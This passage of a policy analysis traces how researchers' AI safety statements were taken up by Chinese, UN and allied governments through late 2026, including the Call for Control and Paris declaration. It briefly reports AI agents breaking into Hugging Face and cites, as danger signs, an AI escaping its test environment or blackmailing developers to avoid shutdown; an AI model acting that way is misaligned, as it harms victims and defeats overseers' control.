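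The 2025 Shanghai dialogue ended on 25 July, just before the World AI Conference. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for AI governance "that has broad consensus as soon as possible", and the organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. In the English version published by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the plan opens with AI's "unprecedented opportunities" and "unparalleled risks and challenges". The plan came out within days of the scientists' new statement, but the timing is poor evidence that the statement influenced it. Officials had almost certainly settled the plan's text before they saw the statement, because a government is very unlikely to have drafted an international action plan that quickly.

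Xi Jinping went further in his opening address to the conference in July 2026. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, collected specialists' reactions in its *Forum*, where Rebecca Arcesati identifies the speech as Xi's first known reference to a loss of control specific to AI. Xi also called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and ways to respond to emergencies. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor, expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules about what Chinese companies may publish.

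Specialists disagree about what Xi meant. "Control" has long been common in Chinese AI policy, and Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She sees no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Xiaomeng Lu suggests that as Chinese models approach the frontier, the leadership has more reason to show foreign audiences, including the signatories of the Red Lines call, that it shares their concerns. Lu adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the makers of the underlying models.

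None of these officials is known to have cited a statement from the dialogues. Their language resembles some of the scientists' demands, but phrases about risk and control are too common to prove a connection by themselves. The Politburo's combination of monitoring, warning and emergency response is more distinctive, but it is weaker evidence than the match between *Pacing the Frontier* and the leaders' Call for Control, where whole phrases appear in both texts in the same order.

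Chinese policy on open models conflicts with the London signatories' position. Xi's speech, as published in People's Daily (2026), encourages open source and sharing. Three months earlier, the signatories had argued that delays were particularly important for the most capable open-weight models, because nobody can undo their release. Some of the scientists' allies side with the government. Fu wrote in 2025 that open models could be safer because outsiders can find their flaws, and he challenged Bengio by name, although the two had signed the same statements in Beijing and Venice.

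The Shanghai signatories' request for an international body has also been matched only superficially. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li had proposed a year before. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The scientists wanted a body that would coordinate standards and help to verify that nobody crossed the red lines, but the officials' description gives no indication that the new organisation will inspect anyone. A smaller initiative comes closer to what the London signatories requested when they asked the leading AI countries to develop the ability to evaluate models. In July 2026 CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their evaluation methods.

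### Does a host decide what researchers agree on?

A host influences who attends, what they discuss and what is out of scope. Critics can fairly object that an agreement reached this way reflects what the governments concerned already tolerate. For example, people whom Singapore invites to agree on technical research are likely to do so.

The contents of the Singapore Consensus partly support this objection. Casper and Mindermann emphasise "areas of mutual interest", research that rivals can share with little or no harm to their competitive position. They compare it to Boeing and Airbus exchanging information on aviation safety. Agreement on such subjects is the easiest to reach and the least informative. None of the seven areas in the note for policymakers is surveillance, censorship or military AI, on which the governments represented at the meeting would probably have disagreed. The London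 statement has a similar slant. It focuses on threats from terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, whom Washington and Beijing can both condemn without giving anything up.

But the statements signed in China are no milder than those signed elsewhere, which is evidence that hosting did not determine the outcome. The Beijing statement has the most specific prohibitions of the five. The signatories in Shanghai wanted compulsory evaluations of advanced models, which would have burdened Chinese companies as much as American ones. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, signed in Beijing, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. At the 2024 World AI Conference, on a stage that the Chinese government controls, Yao said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

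This comparison can rule out a strong effect of the venue, but not a general effect of living under a government that punishes dissent. Chinese scientists return home after a meeting in Oxford or Venice, so they may be just as careful there as in Beijing. Subjects they could not safely raise anywhere would be missing from all five statements.

Defenders of these meetings reply that few other channels bring American and Chinese researchers together. In 2025 Singer and colleagues saw little interest in Washington in working with the new Chinese association. American legislators had proposed restrictions on joint AI research with China, and the US government had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the 2024 dialogue, on a trade blacklist. The *International AI Safety Report* also has Chinese advisers, but it is not allowed to recommend policy. In Singapore in 2026,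 staff from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on the same text as staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

This is a good reason to hold the meetings, but it does not make the agreement more independent. The organisers could publish early drafts and record which proposals failed and why. Readers could then see whether a subject is missing because the researchers rejected it or because nobody felt able to raise it.

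State involvement makes a statement more useful for some purposes. An independent professor's signature shows what one scientist believes, but when two employees of a state-backed Chinese body sign a text saying that AI systems already undermine their creators' control, they probably expect their superiors to accept it. An American official who wanted to know whether Beijing would discuss loss of control could learn more from those two signatures than from a hundred professors', though they would not show what Beijing was prepared to do about it.

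## The United Nations and groups of states: the red lines deadline and the declarations of autumn 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, there is no such agreement. Governments signed two declarations on frontier AI that autumn, one in New York and one in Paris. Neither prohibits anything, but both cover testing, incident reporting and common standards, which researchers had also asked for.

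### From the launch to the Geneva Dialogue

The organisers suggested several occasions on which governments could start work on an agreement.

| Occasion | What the organisers hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brief from the UN's scientific panel | A scientific consensus on red lines that inspectors could check | The first brief covered the breach at Hugging Face |
| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | States endorse a first set of red lines | The organisers held a workshop in Delhi and report no endorsement |
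| G7 summit, Évian, June 2026 | Willing countries promote the idea | Leaders agreed on measures to protect children online |
| Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | An outcome document listing red lines | No sign of such a list |
| End of 2026 | A UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement opening treaty talks | No sign of either by early December |

No government is known to have endorsed the call by name. The organisers launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and cited the support of 11 former heads of state and ministers, who could no longer commit their countries. The United States in effect refused the request that week, when Michael Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI.

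The India summit was the first chance for states to act. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies had promised to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. The campaign's organisers wanted governments in Delhi to turn those separate company promises into shared limits. In their later account of the campaign, they mention Delhi only as the site of one of six workshops. They would surely have publicised an endorsement by even one state, so the lack of any mention is fairly good evidence that there was none.

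Governments knew about the request, since representatives from Brazil, Britain, Canada, Denmark, India, Japan, Singapore and the EU attended the workshops. Canada, Denmark, Singapore and the European Commission were among the first to sign the New York declaration a few months later, and Britain and Japan joined the Paris one. Brazil and India are on neither early list of signatories. The workshops may have persuaded some of these governments, but a government that sends someone to a workshop on red lines is probably already interested in AI safety.

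The organisers overstate their political support. In an answer about what has happened since the launch, they write that Premier Li Qiang of China, US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis have voiced support for binding international guardrails. Francis died five months before the launch, and Vance belongs to the administration that refused the request.

The G7, a group of large advanced economies, came closest to endorsing a specific red line. France, which held the presidency, had named AI safety as a priority. At Évian the leaders called for coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to Tanner and colleagues. The organisers give a ban on systems that produce such images as one example of a red line. But governments had strong reasons to act against child abuse without prompting from AI researchers, and the leaders' other discussions of AI were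 about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents.

### What governments wanted from the Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN member states and to companies, academics and civil society groups. Six months of consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

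Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and public institutions they need to use and regulate AI. Most governments have good reason to want this help. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. A red line against self-replicating AI would require little of most governments, because no company in their country is close to crossing it, but it also wouldn't help a health ministry that cannot afford computing time.

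This helps to explain why few opposed the red lines request but no one championed it. The researchers were asking governments to spend diplomatic effort on what was, for most of them, a second priority at best. The ranking gives only the order of governments' priorities, so it does not show that they oppose safety measures, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly in the consultation. It is also weak evidence about the American and Chinese governments, whose companies a red line would mainly affect.

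Researchers who want support from the rest of the world may have to offer access to AI along with limits on it. The New York declaration offered both, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed it. Nobody has said that the consultation led its drafters to include access, but they were responding to the same concern.

The allies and rivals of the two leading powers did not use Geneva to negotiate limits on AI. The American delegate, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Commission's representative wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. At a later meeting of policy specialists, some participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's current mandate allows only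 one more session, in New York in May 2027, five months after the red lines deadline.

The scientific panel is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Its next planned briefs cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of different methods of governing AI. The last brief could assess prohibitions, but the panel may not recommend one.

### The UN human rights chief's appeals

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made the official statement that most clearly echoed the red lines request. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that the countries hosting AI development, and those in its supply chain, should agree on international red lines. Everyone acknowledged the need for governance, he said, "but where is the action?" Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, also reports that Türk named two signs that an AI system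 is too powerful: escaping its test environment and blackmailing its developers to avoid being switched off.

These are more specific than any red line the organisers were willing to endorse themselves. But Türk speaks for a UN office and cannot commit any state, so his speech is not uptake by a government.

A week later he published an open letter on frontier AI. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and said that the few states hosting the leading companies had a particular duty to hold them accountable. He wanted these states to require reports of serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do and make companies check the systems' effects on human rights, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He also wanted China and the United States to align their rules so that companies would not gain by moving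 to the laxer country.

Two campaign groups highlight another part of Türk's appeal, on recursive self-improvement, but describe it slightly differently. Writing for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) says that Türk urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. AI Safety Connect and its partners say that he asked companies to limit it. In both accounts the companies would limit themselves, and neither group reports that Türk called for a law.

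Türk made this appeal ten days before AI Safety Connect published its statement on recursive self-improvement, which cites him, so he cannot have been responding to that text. Researchers had proposed a similar limit in Beijing in 2024, but Türk had more recent reasons to be alarmed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned on 8 September, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, which Türk welcomed, had appeared two days before the letter.

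### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Parts of its opening closely follow *Pacing the Frontier*, but the leaders' requests are different:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
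2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

Counts of the signatories vary because the text stayed open to new signatories. The President of Finland listed 22 people on the first day, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, along with Ursula von der Leyen, who had read out the extinction statement in 2023. Foreign ministers represented Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries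 and the EU*, counted 21 countries. By the end of the week, AI Safety Connect referred to more than 27 heads of state and government.

The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign at first. France and Britain were promoting their own initiatives, so their absence probably does not mean they disagreed. But none of the first signatories was home to a leading frontier developer, so they were calling for control of companies mostly outside their jurisdiction.

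A journalist from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what such an appeal would change. He conceded that it was a fair question and said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means available, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the leading research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

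Micaelsen understates what the signatories could do together. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the Future of Life Institute's response to that week's events, Aguirre (2026) proposes that countries shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of their markets. The EU, Canada and Australia are valuable customers, and they could make testing a condition of sale without US approval. The leaders who signed the Call head governments that can make testing mandatory, but they addressed their request for "mandatory" testing to the companies, which cannot impose it on their competitors.

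The third request is the closest to a red line, but it asks governments to meet if a company's model crosses one of the Call's thresholds, rather than to forbid crossing them. The leaders did not say where the thresholds should be or what governments should decide when they met.

The two initiators also seem to have disagreed about speed. Støre said the most advanced models should develop at a pace that allows people to stay in control, which is close to what the employees of the AI companies wanted. Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he thought cooperation was best. If he saw slowing down as an alternative to cooperation, that might help explain why the Call does not mention pacing. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* instead wanted countries to cooperate so that a slowdown would be possible.

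A government can sign a declaration of this kind and also support a pro-growth approach to AI. In June the US State Department had held a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, where the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement in favour of that approach. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU all joined Pax Silica that month and then signed the Call in September. Growth and testing would conflict only if a government had to delay a profitable model, which neither text requires.

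### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that week's General Assembly debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In his last address to world leaders as UN Secretary-General, António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. That phrase is closer to the employees' request than anything in the Call for Control is, but it may equally have come from Amodei's essay, which had made "pacing" a familiar word by then.

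On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened it as a briefing, a format in which members speak but do not normally adopt anything. France argued that the Council should discuss the subject because AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain.

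France took the strongest position of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN and build a global system for governing AI, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). That went further than the Call for Control, which France had not signed. Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when states also had to regulate a technology with great promise and great danger.

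Ed Miliband, speaking for Britain, said governments had to make AI safe, make AI companies transparent and prepare better for accidents. He argued that countries would get the full benefits of AI only once it was regulated. He also pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek common standards.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international solidarity and equal attention to development and safety. He warned countries against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique", AsiaOne reports, and wanted them to promote open-source models. He was almost certainly criticising the United States and its technology alliances, but the same objection could apply to any group of willing states, including the one that had just signed the Call for Control. The red lines organisers had proposed such a group as a way around the great powers' disagreements, but China is unlikely to join if it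 sees the group as a clique.

Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must control AI but said each country should choose its own controls. Kratsios repeated that the United States rejects new global structures. Three of the five countries that can veto a Security Council resolution had therefore either rejected an international regime or objected to how a smaller group might build one.

The Council also heard from Yoshua Bengio and three company heads. Bengio attended as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, whose reports may not prescribe policy, but he called for shared incident reporting and for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Amodei, one of the company heads, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance,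 global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This prohibition was the meeting's most specific proposal for a red line, and it resembles one of the examples on the red lines page. Amodei presented it as the easy part of a larger programme of testing and verification.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into, wanted developers to share full records of what their agents do. He opposed basing decisions on fear and science-fiction imagery. His testimony shows that the victim of a loss-of-control incident can support tighter disclosure without accepting the language of the extinction statement.

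The Center on International Cooperation also refers to a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, but its terms are unclear. If it requires the two countries to tell each other about serious incidents, it would fit what Bengio had asked for and be a useful start on verification, but it would not limit what either country could build.

### Who signed in Paris

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first countries to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The Prime Minister of Canada lists four other organisations as signatories: Bengio's research group LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect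 and Ifri, a French institute for international relations.

By the next day, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, bringing the list to nine states, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). That version leaves out the four research and civil society groups and the Japanese company Sakana AI. Nobody has announced that they withdrew, so the omissions may be clerical.

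The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Macron wrote afterwards that "everyone" had made commitments, which was too broad.

The declaration is difficult to classify because heads of government signed it, but companies and researchers also made promises in it. Bengio, for example, briefed the Security Council and then was among the signatories in Paris. Governments did not necessarily take the researchers' ideas in the declaration from an earlier statement, since the researchers could have proposed them at the meeting itself.

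### What the signatories promised

None of the commitments is legally binding in itself, and none has a date or a budget. The Dutch government classifies the text as a "diplomatic statement". Some commitments are worded considerably more strongly than others.

| Commitment | Strength of the wording | Comparison with researchers' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | A promise, but without shared limits | The statement on recursive self-improvement asks for a common threshold |
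| Publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public repository | A promise; the contents are left open | Close to the request that auditors be free to publish, except for the exclusion of sensitive results |
| Comply with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities | Depends on each country having such standards | Close to the pause letter's demand for regulators, where a regulator exists |
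| Developers disclose risks and support independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate" for evaluators | Weaker than auditors who set the scope of their own tests |
| Developers can shut down models they control, including during training and internal use | A promise | The closest match; it covers systems the public never sees |
| Clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Policymakers "recognize the need" | The pause letter and the statement on recursive self-improvement ask for liability |
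| Share information on serious incidents | A general promise; signatories will explore whether a new mechanism would help | Weaker than compulsory, public reporting |
| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | A promise by policymakers | Could protect employees like the anonymous signers of *Pacing the Frontier* |

The shutdown commitment is the most substantial. Developers agreed to have ways to restrict, pause or stop their models, even during training. A company that automates its own research would need such a mechanism to regain control, and without the commitment outsiders would have no reason to think it had one. But the developers did not agree on when they would use the mechanism, and competition would still put pressure on them not to use it.

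The signatories made no commitment on pacing, red lines or recursive self-improvement. They mention loss of control among the risks that the new evaluation framework should address. Developers acknowledge only that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that this risk needs attention. The scientists who met in London in April had wanted governments to delay the most capable of these models.

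Some of the promises are thin, as the treatment of verification shows. In the Dutch government's version and the Élysée's, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version lacks the last two words, which may have been a late addition. Verification does not appear among the commitments that follow.

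The clause on liability could work in the companies' favour. Policymakers said clearer rules should protect people who suffer harm and give AI companies "legal certainty". Six weeks earlier, Brakel had welcomed the proposals of world leaders and company heads but warned against "governments building a liability shield for these companies". The Paris wording does not create such a shield, but the laws that governments write next could.

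The organisers of the red lines call were divided over the result. CeSIA, one of the two groups behind the call, said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Nicolas Miailhe, who founded the other group, The Future Society, signed for AI Safety Connect. Both responses make sense. The declaration is weak compared with a request for enforceable prohibitions, but an organiser who wants companies and governments to keep negotiating still has a reason to join.

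CeSIA's judgement is more relevant to uptake, because the organisers had asked for an agreement that would bind unwilling developers, and the most reluctant ones stayed away from Paris.

### Where the request stands in December 2026

By the standard in the signed text, governments are about to miss the deadline, because they have no agreed list of red lines to enforce. There is also no sign that they have met the organisers' looser standard, a formal step towards negotiations. The Call for Control, a joint statement by a group of willing states, is the closest anyone has come. But exploring an institution falls well short of negotiating a treaty, and CeSIA and The Future Society themselves were still asking for negotiations three days after the Call appeared.

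Some of the red lines may advance separately. The red lines organisers include autonomous weapons among their examples, and Brakel's institute co-sponsored a forum in New York at which ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a treaty on such weapons in November. However, campaigners and diplomats had worked on that issue for years before the red lines call, so even a treaty would be poor evidence of the call's influence.

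The United States refused the request for red lines, but most governments neither refused nor ignored it. Many sent people to the workshops, heard the request and then signed something milder that included testing and incident reporting. Researchers had wanted both measures, so this may be a partial success for the statements as a group. However, governments would probably have agreed on the same measures after the summer's break-ins even if nobody had asked for red lines.

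There is little sign yet of follow-up to the Paris declaration, such as the public repository or the shared format for test results, though only four weeks have passed. Britain has said the most about what comes next. On 30 November Andy Burnham called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" on human control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Despite the phrase's similarity to "red line", Burnham used it for a general principle and did not propose a specific prohibition.

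His government has not settled the details. The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins asked whether the British presidency of the G20 would cover the security of AI systems, AI-enabled cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied on 27 November that AI would be at the heart of the presidency, "in both opportunities and risks", and that priorities would follow after the G20's Miami summit (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). He did not confirm that the presidency would cover any of the three subjects.

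The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives it an advantage over the groups that met in New York and Paris. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of both countries. Britain will have to persuade them after the organisers' deadline has passed. The United States has already told the Security Council twice that it does not want a global regime.

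## Do statements come before or after official assessments?

In 2023 researchers issued their warnings before any official assessment of them existed. Since the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, statements and assessments have alternated, and some statements have drawn openly on the assessments. A statement leads if its signatories make a claim before it appears in an official assessment, and lags if they repeat or draw on an existing assessment. The same statement can do both if its signatories attach a new request to an old claim.

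### The documents in order

| Earlier text | Later text | Days between | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Britain commissions the *International AI Safety Report*, 2 November 2023 | 156 | Statement |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Interim version of the report, 17 May 2024 | 353 | Statement |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | First full report, 29 January 2025 | 610 | Statement |
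| Oxford statement, 31 October 2023 | Britain commissions the report, 2 November 2023 | 2 | Statement |
| Beijing statement, 11 March 2024 | Interim version, 17 May 2024 | 67 | Statement |
| First full report, 29 January 2025 | First Singapore Consensus meeting, 26 April 2025 | 87 | Assessment |
| Superintelligence statement, 22 October 2025 | Second full report, 3 February 2026 | 104 | Statement |
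| Second full report, 3 February 2026 | Second Singapore Consensus meeting, 18 May 2026 | 104 | Assessment |
| UN Panel's preliminary report, 1 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | 27 | Assessment |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | UN Panel's first thematic brief, 21 September 2026 | 55 | Statement |
| UN Panel's first thematic brief, 21 September 2026 | Statement on recursive self-improvement, 24 September 2026 | 3 | Assessment |

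In 2023, researchers issued their statement well before any official assessment because nobody had yet commissioned one. Setting up an international project and writing the text took most of the 353 days between the extinction statement and the interim report. The British government was already proposing an expert panel by 19 October 2023, 142 days after the statement.

Even when a statement comes shortly before an official assessment, it may not have prompted it. The Oxford statement appeared two days before Britain commissioned the report, but a government needs more than two days to organise an international scientific review.

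Assessments also have a cut-off date for evidence, which falls before publication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used research published before December 2025 for a report that appeared on 3 February. The table shows 104 days between the superintelligence statement and the report, but the statement preceded the cut-off by less than six weeks. The time from statement to cut-off is more relevant to whether a statement influenced an assessment, because the writers could hardly have used a statement that came out after the cut-off.

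The Singapore Consensus is the clearest case of a statement that came after an official assessment. According to the Singapore Conference on AI, the first edition "builds on" the *International AI Safety Report*, and Casper and Mindermann describe the second as an "agenda-focused complement" to it. The contributors' own account establishes that the Consensus draws on the report, and the 87-day gap between the two documents adds little further evidence.

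*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, contains no such acknowledgement and does not mention the Panel. The United Nations (2026) released the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July, and the employees' statement came out on 28 July, the Tuesday before Nolan reported it. The statement had more than 1,100 signatures on launch day, so the employees had probably settled the wording well before then, perhaps before the Panel's report was public.

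### Three claims and who made them first

A new statement can contain older claims, so we checked the order of the claims separately from the order of the statements. The table gives the earliest clear example of each claim among the texts since 2023.

| Claim | Researchers' statement | Official assessment, at the latest | Government declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could escape human control | Pause letter, 29 March 2023 | Interim report, 17 May 2024 (415 days later) | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 (217 days later) |
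| Risk thresholds should be set in advance | Oxford statement, 31 October 2023 | First full report, 29 January 2025 (456 days later) | Ministers' statement in Seoul, 22 May 2024 (204 days later) |
| Automated AI research could outrun oversight | Beijing statement, 11 March 2024 | Second full report, 3 February 2026 (694 days later) | None by early December 2026 |

These intervals are approximate. The researchers' lead would be longer if earlier signed texts on thresholds and automated research exist, and shorter if earlier editions of the assessments mentioned the same subjects.

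#### Loss of control

The fear of losing control of machines is much older than these texts. Bengio and colleagues trace it to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The signatories of the pause letter revived it in 2023 when they warned that companies were building systems nobody could reliably control.

Governments took up researchers' concern about control of AI before any official assessment had examined it. In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, they acknowledged "issues of control" among the risks of frontier AI. The British government commissioned the review of the evidence the next day. The phrase is milder than the pause letter's warning, but its use suggests that governments do not need a scientific assessment before repeating a concern raised by researchers.

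The assessments that followed described the concern as disputed. Bengio and colleagues write that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, and others consider it "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention given how severe it could be. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. They are more definite about current systems, which they say "lack the capabilities to pose such risks".

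Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used firmer language. Its members write that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act. They do not report a split among experts in that passage. The panel had newer evidence, but its report does not define loss of control, so its members may have had milder cases in mind than Bengio and colleagues did. The firmer wording therefore does not prove that scientific opinion had shifted.

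#### Risk thresholds

The Oxford signatories wanted developers to convince regulators that their systems would not cross red lines, and they wanted any system that did to be shut down promptly. Others had similar ideas. Anthropic had published a policy with its own capability thresholds in September 2023. The day before the Oxford statement came out, President Biden signed an order requiring companies to report on training that used more than a set amount of computing.

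At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work on identifying thresholds for severe risks, and AI companies promised to set their own. The ministers could have taken the idea from the scientists, but they are at least as likely to have taken it from company practice.

An assessment can discuss thresholds but cannot demand them. Bengio and colleagues treat thresholds as an unsolved measurement problem. They write that it "remains difficult to assess" how likely a model must be to undermine control before mitigation should become mandatory. Even an agreed threshold might be hard to apply, because capabilities can interact in poorly understood ways. They describe a lack of evidence rather than a dispute between two camps. The Panel's members observe that the thresholds in use "remain defined by the developers, without standardized evaluation or external verification", but do not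 say who should define them instead.

Casper and Mindermann also disclaim any policy role, but they go further by writing that thresholds serve as "early warnings or red lines" and listing agreed thresholds among the research needs common to every policy area.

#### Automated AI research

Scientists in Beijing called in March 2024 for a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human approval, which assumes a danger but does not describe it. *Pacing the Frontier* explicitly warned of "a real risk" that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. If only explicit warnings count, the official assessments came first, with the *International AI Safety Report* preceding *Pacing the Frontier* by 175 days.

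Bengio and colleagues were much less certain than the employees. They write that "experts disagree" about whether automation could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and that the evidence so far "is mixed". They cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that developers would soon make six years' worth of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in two years. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction). Bengio and colleagues also see "major uncertainties" about how much human oversight automated research would need. But they write that if each advance did speed up the next, "decades of progress could happen in years".

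By July the Panel was reporting that AI developers used AI to generate 75% of their new code. It said this creates a feedback loop which "some forecasters expect" to accelerate progress and which makes loss of control more likely.

The employees therefore repeated a claim that two official assessments had already discussed. But they also reported that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Outside scientists could cite forecasts and test results, but they could not say firsthand what people inside the companies expected. The request in *Pacing the Frontier* for tools to pace that research was also new.

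No group of governments has yet repeated the claim about automated research. The Call for Control does not mention it, the Paris declaration has no commitment on it, and Andy Burnham spoke only for Britain when he raised it in November.

### Why assessments sound more cautious

The extinction statement is 22 words long. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the British think tank BISI. An assessment has to cover doubts that a statement can leave out, because researchers who doubt a statement don't sign it.

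Some of the doubters help produce the report. Its senior advisers include Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its questions, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about extreme AI risks. They serve alongside signatories such as Hinton and Russell. Before publication, drafts go to outside specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society groups.

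In an assessment, the signatories' claim becomes one position among several. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts take human extinction seriously as an outcome of losing control, and then explain why others do not. A politician would be wrong to cite that report's mention of extinction as the scientists' conclusion, or its paragraph on the sceptics as a rejection of the warning.

The ban on recommendations has a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers will have to decide whether to set rules on the access and permissions given to AI systems, and they describe the drawbacks of each choice. Governments can still find encouragement in such a text. In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, listed "dangerous capability thresholds" among the "practical approaches" it highlights.

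The UN Panel does not always keep to its own rule. Its members describe AI agents as "a step change that demands action", and in a passage on persuasive chatbots they write that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". They don't propose a law or name an institution, but these remarks are closer to advice than anything in the extinction statement, whose signatories suggested no measures. Assessments and statements differ by degree in how far they give advice, so readers can judge a passage better by its wording than by the type of document it appears in.

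Panel members also speak more freely outside the agreed text. For the launch of the preliminary report, co-chair Maria Ressa told the United Nations that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. In the agreed text, members warn of "catastrophic outcomes". Officials who respond to Ressa's words are responding to her opinion, not to an assessment.

### The same people on both sides

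Yoshua Bengio is the most prominent of many people who have worked on both statements and assessments. He signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, sits on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus and co-chairs the UN Panel.

| Person | Researchers' statements | Official assessments | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Pause letter, extinction statement and others | Chair of the *International AI Safety Report*; co-chair of the UN Panel | Steering committee |
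| Stuart Russell | Extinction and superintelligence statements | Senior adviser to the 2026 report | Steering committee |
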